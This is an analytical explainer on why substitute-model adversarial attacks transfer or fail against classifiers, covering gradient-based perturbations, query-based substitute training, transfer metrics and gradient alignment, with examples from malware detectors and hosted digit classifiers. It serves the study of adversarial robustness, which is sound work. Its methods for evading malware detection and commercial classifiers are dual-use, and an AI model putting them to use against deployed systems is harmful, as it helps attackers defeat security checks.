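# When and why substitute-model attacks fail against recurrent and non-linear classifiers

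## What a substitute-model attack is and what counts as transfer

A substitute-model attack is a way to mislead a classifier without seeing inside it. The attacker trains a model to imitate the classifier, finds small changes to an input that make the imitation give a wrong answer, and submits the changed input to the real classifier. Published results conflict on the common view that these attacks fail against recurrent classifiers, which process a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward, and against strongly non-linear ones. In speech recognition, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues reported that the rate at which such attacks carry over from one recogniser to another is near 0% (*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*). Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) reported 99.99% success against a malware detector built on an LSTM,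 a common kind of recurrent network (*Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*).

Those two figures do not measure the same thing. Seeing why takes some vocabulary.

### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns each input to one of a set of classes, such as an image to "stop sign" or "yield sign", or a program to "malicious" or "benign". Most classifiers compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score, so a small change to one of these inputs can change the answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute scores, to reduce the loss, which grows as the scores move away from the correct answer.

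An attacker can hold the weights fixed and look instead at how the loss changes as the input changes. That is the input gradient: a list with one entry for each feature of the input (each pixel, say), giving the direction and rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack that needs a single step:

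x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct class, J the loss, and ε a small cap on the change to any one feature. Each feature moves by the full ε, up if that increases the loss and down otherwise. If the model misclassifies the resulting input x′, then x′ is an adversarial example. Using such an input against a trained classifier is called evasion, as opposed to poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data.

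A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and classifies the input by whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose it has 1,000 features with weights averaging 0.02 in size, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. If every feature changes by the full 0.1 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2. An input that scored 1.5 drops to −0.5 and changes class, though no single feature moved much. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, no other change within the cap does more damage than this step. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and with ε at a quarter of the pixel range, the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

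### Linear, non-linear and recurrent models

A linear model's score has the same input gradient everywhere, but a non-linear model's score has curvature, so its gradient changes as the input moves. A direction that raises the loss at x may therefore stop raising it a short distance away. Attackers usually respond by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each.

Several different kinds of classifier are non-linear but have no memory. A kernel machine scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples; with the popular RBF kernel, that similarity falls towards zero with distance. A feed-forward neural network passes the input through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its output is flat except for sudden jumps and has no useful gradient. *Why Do Adversarial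 Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attacker can still use gradients against a tree by taking them from a smooth substitute.

A recurrent network adds memory. At step t it combines the current item of the sequence, x_t, with a hidden state left over from the step before:

h_t = tanh(W h_(t−1) + U x_t)

The network learns the weight matrices W and U during training and uses the same ones at every step, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. The classifier typically computes its answer from the final state, so a change to an early item can affect the answer only through every state in between. LSTM and GRU cells add gates, learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state is kept and how much of the new input enters at each step.

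Models within one family also differ in complexity, meaning their capacity to fit the training data. Regularisation, typically a penalty on large weights, reduces this capacity. Complexity in this sense can be compared only between models that use the same learning algorithm, so it can't be used to compare a decision tree with an LSTM.

The claim examined here groups recurrent and strongly non-linear models together, but an early version did not. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, and they listed LSTMs among the designs deliberately made linear to ease training. Their example of a resistant model was the RBF network, a relative of the RBF kernel machine. On that account, an LSTM should be easy to attack. The account has not held up in full. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's behaviour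 between an input and its adversarial version is not linear, and is less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one. The one-step attack still works on many networks, so its success is weak evidence about how linear they are.

### The attack in three stages

In the white-box setting, an attacker has full knowledge of the target, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the target's internals and has to get a gradient from somewhere else. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) got it from a substitute model in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, and the US standards body NIST (2025) describes the method in much the same terms in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

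1. **Imitate.** The attacker trains a substitute to give the same answers as the target. Many papers call this model a surrogate.
2. **Craft.** The attacker runs a white-box attack on the substitute, whose every weight they know.
3. **Transfer.** The attacker submits the result to the target.

The second stage, crafting the inputs, does not use the target's gradient. The attack relies on changes that mislead the substitute also misleading the target, and one stage can succeed even when the next fails. Papernot and colleagues therefore reported two scores: "success rate", the share of crafted inputs that fool the substitute, and "transferability", the share that the target misclassifies. In their test on German traffic signs, at ε = 0.3, the success rate was above 98% but transferability was between 64% and 69%, so about a third of the crafted inputs did not fool the target.

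Some attackers build the substitute by querying the target, submitting inputs of their choice and recording the answers. Papernot's attacker could only query the target, and received class labels without scores. (NIST's summary describes these queries as score-based, but the paper's threat model allows only labels.) Other attackers send the target no queries while preparing the attack. Demontis and colleagues assume an attacker who collects data similar to the target's training data and trains a substitute on it, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise defines a transfer attack as one that sends the target no queries during crafting. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reserves the word "substitute" for models trained on the target's answers. The wider sense, which covers both approaches, is more useful here, but the difference matters for the evidence because an attacker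 can use queries to probe exactly where the target's boundary lies, and cannot learn this from similar data.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, grade attackers by how much they know about the classifier. Some have perfect knowledge, some know the learning algorithm but not the training data, some know neither, and those with "zero knowledge" can only query the classifier. They note that even zero-knowledge attackers know what task the classifier performs and roughly what kind of features it uses. Without knowing the kind of features, an attacker might alter parts of a program that never run, which would not affect a detector that analyzes only what the program does.

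### Three things that papers report as transfer

According to the competition report, anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the two models, the data and other factors. Some of that variation arises because researchers differ in what they count as transfer.

The untargeted rate is the share of examples that push the target into any wrong answer. The targeted rate is the share that push it into the one wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, write the two, for N examples crafted on a substitute and fed once to a target f, as

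untargeted rate = (number of examples with f(x′) ≠ y) / N

targeted rate = (number of examples with f(x′) = c) / N

where c is the chosen class. The second can never exceed the first, since c is itself a wrong answer. (Biggio and Roli call these generic and specific errors, and use "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or service.)

The gap between targeted and untargeted transfer rates depends heavily on how many outputs the target can give. A malware detector has only two, so any wrong verdict on a malicious program is the one the attacker wanted, and the two rates are the same. A speech recogniser can output any sentence. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems that includes new experiments, counts a transfer only if the second recogniser transcribes the attacker's exact text, so a garbled transcript counts as a failure even though the recogniser got the words wrong.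 Abdullah and Karlekar's near-zero figure is also a targeted rate, so it doesn't show how often speech attacks cause other errors. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) added untargeted attacks to its tests of speech recognisers.

The remaining measure allows the attacker to check examples against the target while making them. In the malware study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the attacker uses the substitute's gradient to choose each alteration, queries the target after every one, and continues for as long as the target classifies the program as malicious. The 99.99% is the share of detected programs that got past the LSTM by the end of this process. It is a fair measure of the danger from an attacker who can query freely, but it doesn't measure how likely an example finished on the substitute alone is to work the first time it is tried on the target.

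The same attack can have very different transfer rates depending on what counts as success. For example, say an attacker alters 100 images that a ten-class target classifies correctly, aiming each at a chosen wrong class. Of the altered images, 95 fool the substitute. The target misclassifies 30, but assigns only 2 to the chosen class. The attacker then keeps revising the other 70, checking each revision against the target. Suppose each revision has a one-in-ten chance of causing an error. After 30 revisions, the chance that the target still classifies a given image correctly is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, which leaves about 3 of the 70. A paper could therefore report the transfer rate as 2% (targeted), 30% (untargeted) or 97% (untargeted, with checks against the target).

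*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that untargeted examples transferred far more often than targeted ones. The study used 100 photographs that five image networks all classified correctly. Untargeted examples crafted on one network misled another between 61% and 95% of the time. When the examples were crafted towards a chosen label, the second network gave that label at most 4% of the time. The researchers also sent one set of 100 targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. They judged that 57% of the images drew labels unrelated to the true content, and 2% drew labels close to the chosen one.

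The measured transfer rate also depends on which images are counted. An image that the target already misclassifies will look like a successful attack whatever the attacker does to it, so Liu's group used only images that every network classified correctly, and Wang and colleagues recommend the same. Some older figures include images that the target already got wrong. In Papernot's best-known result, a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the crafted digits. That figure covers all 10,000 images of a standard test set, and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary digits was about 95%, so about five of the 84 percentage points may be errors it would have made without the attack.

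### Two ways for the attack to fail

A low transfer rate can have two explanations. The target may be robust, so that even an attacker with full knowledge of its weights could seldom make it give a wrong answer within the permitted size of change. Or the target may be as vulnerable as any other, but changing the input in the directions that fool the substitute has little effect on it. Demontis and colleagues separate the target's vulnerability, which they tie to the size of its input gradients, from gradient alignment. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the input gradients of the substitute and the target, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

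The two failures look identical in a table of transfer rates. Wang's group tell them apart by dividing the transfer rate by the white-box rate on the same target. Suppose 18% of transferred examples fool each of two targets. If a white-box attack on the first succeeds only 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.9, and the substitute did nearly as well as full knowledge of the target would have. If a white-box attack on the second succeeds 98% of the time, the ratio is about 0.18, and the low transfer rate is almost no evidence that the target is robust. The ratio depends on a competent white-box attack, because a weak one makes the denominator too small and the substitute look better than it is.

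Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much the choice of substitute can matter. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images and attacked each one with adversarial images made using each of the others. Averaged over substitutes, the success rate was 7.21% with one attack method and 19.52% with another. When they instead counted an image as a success if any eligible substitute, with either method, had produced a version that fooled the target, the rate rose to 64.48%. This count excluded substitutes that shared the target's exact network design or had trained on all of its manipulated images. The higher rate is an upper bound, because it allows each image some 60 to 80 attempts and an attacker without queries could not tell which one to send. But the targets were the same detectors throughout, so their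 robustness cannot explain the 7.21% average.

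## How a substitute is trained from the target's answers

An attacker who can query the target does not need a labelled dataset, because the target labels whatever they send. The difficulty is choosing what to send. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images with 784 pixels and 256 shades, and random noise is a poor sample of them. When Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes on noise labelled by the target, the substitutes did not learn to imitate the target. Their solution, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, uses each partly trained substitute to choose the next queries.

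### The training loop

The Jacobian of a classifier is a table with a row for each class and a column for each input feature. Each entry is the rate at which that class's score changes as that feature increases. The attack uses this table repeatedly.

1. The attacker collects a small set of seed inputs, S₀, such as ten images of each digit.
2. They choose a design for the substitute that suits the task: a convolutional network, which scans its input with small filters, for images, or a recurrent one for sequences.
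3. They send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. They train the substitute F on those labels.
5. They make one new input from each input in the set, by moving every feature a distance λ in the direction of the Jacobian's sign. They add the new inputs to the set and return to step 3.

Writing ρ for the round and Õ(x) for the target's label for x, step 5 is

S_(ρ+1) = { x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ } ∪ S_ρ

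where J_F(x)[Õ(x)] is the Jacobian's row for the class that the target assigned to x. With λ = 0.1, a pixel at 0.40 with a positive entry moves to 0.50, and a pixel at 0.70 with a negative entry moves to 0.60. The arithmetic resembles Goodfellow's one-step attack, but these images don't have to fool anything. Their job is to collect labels in the directions where the substitute's output changes fastest, since those are the places where it most needs correcting.

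With a positive λ, the step raises the substitute's score for the label the target gave, so the input moves deeper into that class. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, flipped the sign of λ every three rounds, which raised a substitute's agreement with a neural-network target from 78% to 89% of test labels. This is possibly because inputs that always move the same way soon reach the limits of the valid pixel range. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, reran the method using the sign of the loss gradient instead. For the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the assigned class's score, this is the original step with λ negated, so their queries move away from the assigned class from the first round.

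### Counting the queries

Each round doubles the training set, and only the new half needs labels from the target, so the total number of queries equals the size of the set. With n seeds, ρ rounds require n × 2^ρ queries. For 100 seeds, that is 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten.

Reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length, stops the doubling. The attacker runs σ ordinary rounds, then in each later round draws κ inputs from the set and moves only those. The cost becomes

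n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ)

With n = 100, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ρ = 10, this is 100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 3,600 queries, about 1/28 of the original number. With fewer queries, the substitute's agreement with the neural-network target fell from 89% to 83%, which is still higher than the original loop achieved without the alternating step.

### The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

In 2016 the loop succeeded against classifiers hosted by three companies. The researchers had created these classifiers themselves by uploading the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and letting each service train on it automatically, so nobody relied on them as products. They attacked each classifier using only the labels it returned. They crafted the adversarial digits with the one-step attack at ε = 0.3, which changes each pixel by up to 30% of its range.

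Papernot and colleagues got their 84.24% against MetaMind with a neural-network substitute grown from 150 MNIST test images. When they grew the substitute from 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the figure was 78.72%, so the attack did not depend on having seeds from the target's own dataset. Against Amazon and Google, the headline figures of 96.19% and 88.94% came from logistic-regression substitutes trained with 800 queries. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow also tried neural substitutes and larger budgets:

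| Queries | Amazon, neural substitute | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural substitute | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with alternating steps and reservoir sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Both hosted classifiers were about 92% accurate on ordinary digits, so, as with MetaMind, ordinary errors may account for part of each misclassification rate (here up to eight points). The Amazon result also has little bearing on non-linear targets. According to Amazon's documentation, its service trained logistic regression, so the 96.19% is for a linear substitute attacking a linear target. Google did not disclose what kind of model it used.

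### How closely the labels match

The same researchers used the version of the loop that needs fewer queries to train neural-network substitutes for five kinds of digit classifier. The substitutes gave the same label as the target on 83% of test images when the target was logistic regression or another neural network, 82% when it was a nearest-neighbour classifier, 77% when it was a support vector machine (a linear classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the training examples), and only 49% when it was a decision tree.

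The tree's non-differentiable output can't fully explain why it was hard to copy, although the researchers suggested it as the reason. A nearest-neighbour classifier returns the label of the closest training image, so its output also changes abruptly, yet the substitute copied it well. Part of the shortfall came from using reservoir sampling to save queries. Without it, the substitute's agreement with the tree was 61% to 63%.

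Trees are also easier to copy with other trees. *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers* (Ali and Eshete, 2020) describes an attack on a malware detector built from gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. With 150,000 labels, a substitute of the same type agreed with the detector on 97% of programs, while substitutes of three other types agreed on 86% to 90%. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes an attack that copies random forests exactly, but it requires a target that returns, as an explanation of its answer, a similar input that would have received a different answer.

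A substitute can also fail to imitate a linear target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained support vector machines as substitutes, using a query rule adapted to them. The substitutes matched 80% of the labels assigned by another support vector machine but only 12% of those assigned by logistic regression. The classes were the ten digits, so guessing would match about 10%. Logistic regression has flat decision boundaries, so curvature in the target cannot explain the failure.

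A substitute can be useful without being accurate. The two used against MetaMind classified only 81% and 67% of ordinary digits correctly. Papernot and colleagues concluded that accuracy and transfer have no strong correlation, based on a traffic-sign test in which attacks built on a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those built on two with 71%. In their own digit experiments, however, the correlation works out at about 0.88 across nine substitutes of different designs, with accuracy from 69% to 83% and transfer from 43% to 76%. Design may explain some of this correlation, because the three substitutes that transferred worst were the three without convolutional layers.

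### Matching labels, different gradients

A substitute can assign the same labels as the target to test inputs and still be wrong about which way the target's decision boundary lies from those inputs. An attacker needs that direction to craft an adversarial example, but can learn from a label only which side of the boundary an input is on. Label agreement on test inputs, which *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes as a measure of how precisely the attacker has copied the target's decision boundaries, therefore doesn't establish that the substitute has the direction right.

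Suppose two models score an input x as f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x), and each labels it "positive" or "negative" by the sign of its score. The sine term never exceeds 0.1 in size, so the labels match whenever |x| is greater than 0.1. On inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the models agree about 98% of the time. Yet the slope of f is always 1, while the slope of g is 1 + 10 cos(100x), which ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative for about 47% of inputs.

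Suppose g is the substitute, f is the target, and the attacker wants to change the classification of x = 0.53 to negative. The slope of g at that point is about −8, so the attacker increases x to lower the score, which moves x away from the target's boundary. If f is the substitute and g is the target, the substitute's slope is 1, so the attacker decreases x. A step of 0.7 takes x to −0.17, where g is also negative. In this example, the attack fails when the substitute is ragged but succeeds when the target is ragged, provided the step is long enough to get past the ripples.

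Substitutes learn something about the target's gradients. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the two models' input gradients, pixel by pixel, using a chi-square statistic that grows as the signs depart from independence. Their substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, compared with 596 for a pair of random sign patterns. These scores show that the gradients are related, but not how useful the relation is to an attacker, since the substitute with the lowest score had the highest transfer rate of the nine. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses a more direct measure, the cosine between the two gradients averaged over 1,000 photographs. Researchers who have both models can compute it, but a black-box attacker has no access to the target's gradients.

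Moshruba and Parsa provide the best evidence of how far label agreement can mislead. They attacked an ordinary neural network for MNIST digits with substitutes of the same design, changing only the rule for choosing queries. Each attack had a budget of 102,400 queries. They measured agreement on test digits and on images of random pixels, and crafted adversarial examples on each substitute with perturbations capped at about a quarter of the pixel range.

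| How the attacker chose new queries | Agreement, test digits | Agreement, random images | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many steps towards a random wrong class | 98.4% | 62.1% | 71.2% | 50.3% |
| One step, as in Papernot's method | 96.1% | 60.0% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| Changes of brightness only | 83.4% | 30.9% | 25.2% | 6.6% |
| Several small steps away from the assigned class | 87.0% | 21.1% | 12.0% | 1.0% |

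The top two substitutes differ by about two points in label agreement on test digits, but one has more than four times the targeted transfer rate of the other. Moshruba and Parsa's explanation is that targeted examples work only if the substitute has learned which class lies beyond each boundary, and queries aimed at random wrong classes cover all of those boundaries.

Ranking the four substitutes by how often they agree with the target on random images also ranks them correctly by transfer. This seems to support *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit models' explanations. It recommends measuring agreement on inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space, because ordinary test data may never reach some branches of a tree. But in Moshruba and Parsa's results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the more a substitute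 agreed with the target on random images, the less its examples transferred. None of those substitutes matched more than 31% of the target's labels on real photographs, so the results are a poor test of a successful copy, but they do show that agreement on random images can't replace measuring transfer.

The same study includes a spiking network as a target. Such a network passes signals as on-off pulses over a series of time steps, and it has a kind of memory because each neuron carries a decaying charge from one step to the next. This one converted pixels to pulses at random, so the same image could get different labels on different queries. Papernot's method produced a substitute that agreed with the network on 90.3% of test digits, but only 1.9% of targeted examples transferred. The researchers then queried each input five times and kept the most common label, without increasing the total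 number of queries. Agreement barely changed, at 90.2%, but targeted transfer rose to 12.0%, about the same as for the ordinary network. On this dataset, at least, noisy labels rather than memory explain most of the spiking network's resistance to transfer.

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, argue that queries determine a substitute's behavior in only part of the input space, so many different substitutes fit the answers about equally well. In one experiment they copied a classifier that predicts income from census records, then made thousands of variants of the copy by randomly switching off 1% to 3% of its units. Each variant differed from the original copy on at most about 10% of people, but between 20% and 74% of people got a different answer from at least one variant. Those larger percentages would grow with the number of variants,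 so they overstate how much two typical copies differ. They also found that the variants' predicted probabilities spread widely for some people, though they did not compare gradients. But if the target's answers don't determine an input's label, they are unlikely to determine the gradient there.

An attacker may not even know how often the substitute's labels match the target's on real data. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained substitutes for CIFAR-10 classifiers on pictures from an image generator. One substitute agreed with its target on 97.5% of held-out generated pictures, but on only 74% of real photographs. Adversarial examples made with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the substitute's boundary, transferred at rates between 0% and 16%. They attribute these low rates to the small size of the changes. A change that only just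 crosses the substitute's boundary fails if the target's lies slightly further out, so tiny changes are a severe test of whether the attacker has copied the boundary's position.

All this applies to attackers who see only labels, but targets can return more. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) distinguishes between labels, probabilities and explanations computed from gradients. Raw gradients give the attacker information that labels omit, and according to the explanation survey, they can come close to revealing the model's parameters.

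### Why irregular targets cost more queries

Papernot and colleagues reported that a substitute needs more queries when the target has more input features or is more complex. A one-dimensional example shows why an irregular decision boundary matters. Suppose a target labels the numbers from 0 to 1, and the label changes once. Starting from the two ends, the attacker can query the midpoint, keep the half where the label changes, and repeat. Ten queries locate the change to within 0.001.

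If the answer instead flips every 0.01, the attacker needs a query in each of the 100 segments to find them all, then four more for each of the 99 boundaries to reach the same precision, or about 500 in all. If they stop at 50 queries, they will miss at least half the segments, and the substitute's answers there will depend on how its training fills the gaps. With more input features, there are also more directions in which the queries can miss a boundary.

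A network's size does not reliably predict this kind of irregularity. Oliynyk and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 targets, using the same substitute design and 45,000 queries for each. Agreement on test photographs was 91.7% for a network of 5 million weights, 93.4% for one of 21 million, and 95.4% for another of 21 million that had first been trained on a larger image collection. Agreement rose with the target's accuracy because substitutes learned correct answers far more easily than mistakes. When substitute and target shared a design, the substitute reproduced 98% of the most accurate target's correct answers but only 51% of its errors.

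A large network that has learned its task well may be easy to imitate, since the substitute can learn most of its behaviour by learning the same task. The substitute is worst at copying the target's mistakes. This makes an attack harder, because an adversarial example has to exploit one of those mistakes.

### Substitutes that use different features

An attacker who doesn't know which features the target uses can guess them or train a substitute on a different representation of the input. Ali and Eshete did the latter with a second malware detector, a convolutional network that classifies Windows programs from their raw bytes. For their substitutes, they converted the programs to images and retrained only the last layer of a public image-recognition network, using 16,000 programs that the target had labelled. The substitutes agreed with the target on 82% or 89% of new programs, depending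 on the conversion method. A substitute with the target's own design and features agreed on 80%.

Those percentages are less impressive because 83% of the programs in the comparison set were malicious. A substitute that labelled every program malicious would have scored about as high as the two lower figures. The 89% is better evidence that a substitute can match the target's labels without sharing its features.

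Whether its gradients would be any use is another matter. In the pictures behind the 89% figure, the colour of each pixel shows the entropy of a block of bytes:

E = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of bytes in the block that have the value i. Entropy depends only on how often each value occurs, so reordering the bytes leaves the pixel unchanged, although a target that reads the bytes in sequence may respond to their order. In the other direction, a gradient that favours a brighter pixel doesn't tell the attacker which bytes to alter, or which alterations would leave the program working. The cosine between the two models' gradients is not even defined until someone translates pixels into bytes. Ali and Eshete wrote that attacks on the substitute would succeed on the target "by transitivity", but they did not test this.

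Models given the same images can still rely on different features. Oliynyk and colleagues trained a small substitute from scratch on generated pictures. It agreed on 68% of photographs with each of two targets that had also been trained from scratch, but on only 51% with a target that had been pretrained on a larger collection. The pretrained target was the most accurate of the three, so here a shared training history mattered more than accuracy. Similarly, Mamede and colleagues found that adversarial examples were more likely to transfer between deepfake detectors that had started from the same pretrained network. Many such networks are public, so an attacker can start from the same one as the target without seeing the target's weights.

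## Why a perturbation made for one model affects another

A perturbation computed on a substitute model transfers if it also raises the target's loss enough to change the target's prediction. Demontis and colleagues worked out how large that rise should be when the perturbation is small or the target is nearly linear.

### The loss gained by a transferred step

Write g for the target's input gradient at x, and ĝ for the substitute's. If the target's loss J is roughly a straight slope around x, then adding a change δ to the input gives

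J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ · g

where δ · g multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The attacker wants to make this sum large, but doesn't know g, so they take the best step for the substitute instead. Suppose the cap is on the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), rather than on each feature separately. The best step then has length ε and points straight along ĝ:

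δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

Putting this step into the target's loss gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · cos θ · ‖g‖

where θ is the angle between the two gradients and ‖g‖ is the length of the target's. The length of the substitute's gradient has cancelled out, so a substitute can be badly wrong about how steep the target's loss is, provided it is right about the direction. For an attacker who knows the target's weights, the cosine is 1 and the rise is ε‖g‖, the most that any step of that length can achieve on a straight slope.

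Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), the substitute's is (4, 3), and ε is 0.5. Both gradients have length 5, so the cosine of the angle between them is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96. The transferred step raises the target's loss by 0.5 × 0.96 × 5 = 2.4, compared with 2.5 for a white-box attack. If the substitute's gradient is (4, −3) instead, the two gradients are at right angles and the transferred step raises the loss by 0.

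Whether raising the loss by 2.4 makes the target misclassify an input depends on the target's original score for the correct class. The loss in this derivation is the negative of that score, so the score falls by as much as the loss rises. An input that scored 2 changes class under both attacks, one that scored 2.45 changes class only under the white-box attack, and one that scored 3 keeps its class under both.

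The cosine is exact only when the cap is on the perturbation's total length. If the attacker can instead change each feature by up to 0.5, they use only the signs of the substitute's gradient. A substitute gradient of (4, 3) gives the step (0.5, 0.5), which raises the target's loss by 3.5, as much as a white-box attack would. A substitute gradient of (4, −3) gives the step (0.5, −0.5), which lowers the loss by 0.5. The attacker therefore needs the right sign for the features that matter most to the target.

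### Size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues define three measures, which they average over many inputs:

- S, the size of the target's input gradient, is ‖g‖. (For a cap on each feature, it is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.)
- R, the gradient alignment, is cos θ. On a straight slope it equals the transferred rise in loss divided by the white-box rise.
- V, the variability of the substitute's loss, is the variance of that loss at x when the attacker trains the substitute again and again on fresh samples of data: V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])², where ℓ is the substitute's loss and E is the average over training sets.

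S is a property of the target alone, and regularisation tends to shrink it. It is useful for comparing two versions of the same kind of classifier, but not for comparing a support vector machine with a neural network, because multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes S ten times larger without changing its predictions. Rescaling either model, however, leaves the angle, and therefore R, unchanged, so R can be used to rank an attacker's possible substitute models even when they use different algorithms.

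V, the variance of the substitute's loss across trainings, doesn't appear in the formula for the rise in loss. The argument for using it is that an attacker who takes many steps climbs to a local peak of the substitute's loss. If the peaks move whenever the training data change, the target, which learned from different data, probably has its peaks somewhere else. Suppose one substitute, trained twice, has losses of 1.9 and 2.1 at some input, while another has losses of 0 and 4. Both average 2, but V is 0.01 for the first and 4 for the second. Demontis and colleagues expect simpler substitutes to have lower V and attacks made on them to transfer better, and their experiments broadly agree. But V measures the movement of the peaks only indirectly. If retraining merely added a constant to the loss everywhere, V would be positive but the attacker's steps wouldn't change.

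### What curvature adds

The straight-slope formula ignores curvature. Including it adds a second term:

rise in loss ≈ ε · R · S + ½ · c · ε²

where c is the curvature of the target's loss along the step. Take the example with alignment 0.96 again, and let the curvature be −20 in every direction, so that the slope flattens and then turns downwards. The full step of 0.5 now changes the loss by 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.1. It makes the target slightly more confident in the right answer. Half the step, 0.25, raises the loss by 1.2 − 0.625 = 0.575.

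This curvature also limits a white-box attacker, whose full step gains 2.5 − 2.5 = 0 and whose best gain at any step length is 0.625. Curvature and misalignment are therefore separate causes of failure. Here curvature reduces the best possible gain from 2.5 to 0.625, and misalignment reduces the transfer attacker's best gain by less than a further tenth. A white-box attacker can watch the target's loss and stop at the right point, but a transfer attacker can't. If the substitute's loss is linear where the target's is curved, the transfer attacker will take the full step and gain nothing.

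Curvature can also help the attacker. At +20, the full transferred step would gain 2.4 + 2.5 = 4.9, about twice the gain from the slope alone. So a strongly non-linear target isn't necessarily hard to attack, even with a linear substitute.

### How well alignment predicts transfer

When the target is curved, the alignment between its gradient and the substitute's changes along the step. In the example with curvature −20, the target's gradient is (3, 4) at the original input and (−1, 1) halfway through the step, so its cosine with the substitute's gradient falls from 0.96 to −0.14. Measuring R only at the original input would miss this change.

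Two recent studies found that alignment only weakly predicted how much damage a transferred attack did. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) compared an ordinary neural network, a trainable quantum circuit and two kernel machines. Across pairs of different models, the rank correlation between alignment at the original inputs and damage was only 0.20 (p = 0.70). These figures imply only about six pairs, so the test could easily have missed a real correlation. The study also attributed the apparent differences in damage to how well its substitute had been fitted, which left little for alignment to explain. The kernel machines are stronger evidence that alignment is a weak predictor, because the attacks affected them even though their alignment with the attacks was no better than chance.

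The other study, *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), attacks radar classifiers, using an image-style network as the substitute and three targets, including a recurrent one built from GRU cells. Alignment rose quickly over the first eight or so steps for every attack method, but the method that reached the highest alignment transferred less well than the paper's own. The proposed explanation is that the better-aligned perturbations had settled into narrow regions where the models happened to overlap. If so, the attack needs the models to agree over some distance around a point, not just a high cosine at that point.

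### The linearity hypothesis

The formula explains how aligned gradients lead to transfer, but not why two separately trained models would have them. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. Linear classifiers trained on different samples of one task end up with similar weights, because those are the weights that generalise. Networks that behave almost linearly would then share a gradient direction too. The attacker would only need to move the input far enough in a direction that has a positive cosine with the target model's gradient, rather than find a small pocket of errors.

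Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on a maxout network, which is built from linear pieces. They gave these digits to a linear classifier and to an RBF network, which is much less linear. When the maxout network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks the figure was 54.3%, still far above the 11% expected from independent, evenly spread guesses among the nine wrong digits. The difference fits the hypothesis that linearity makes models err alike. But the RBF network's agreement means either that it also has a strong linear component, as the researchers concluded, or that something besides linearity has the same effect.

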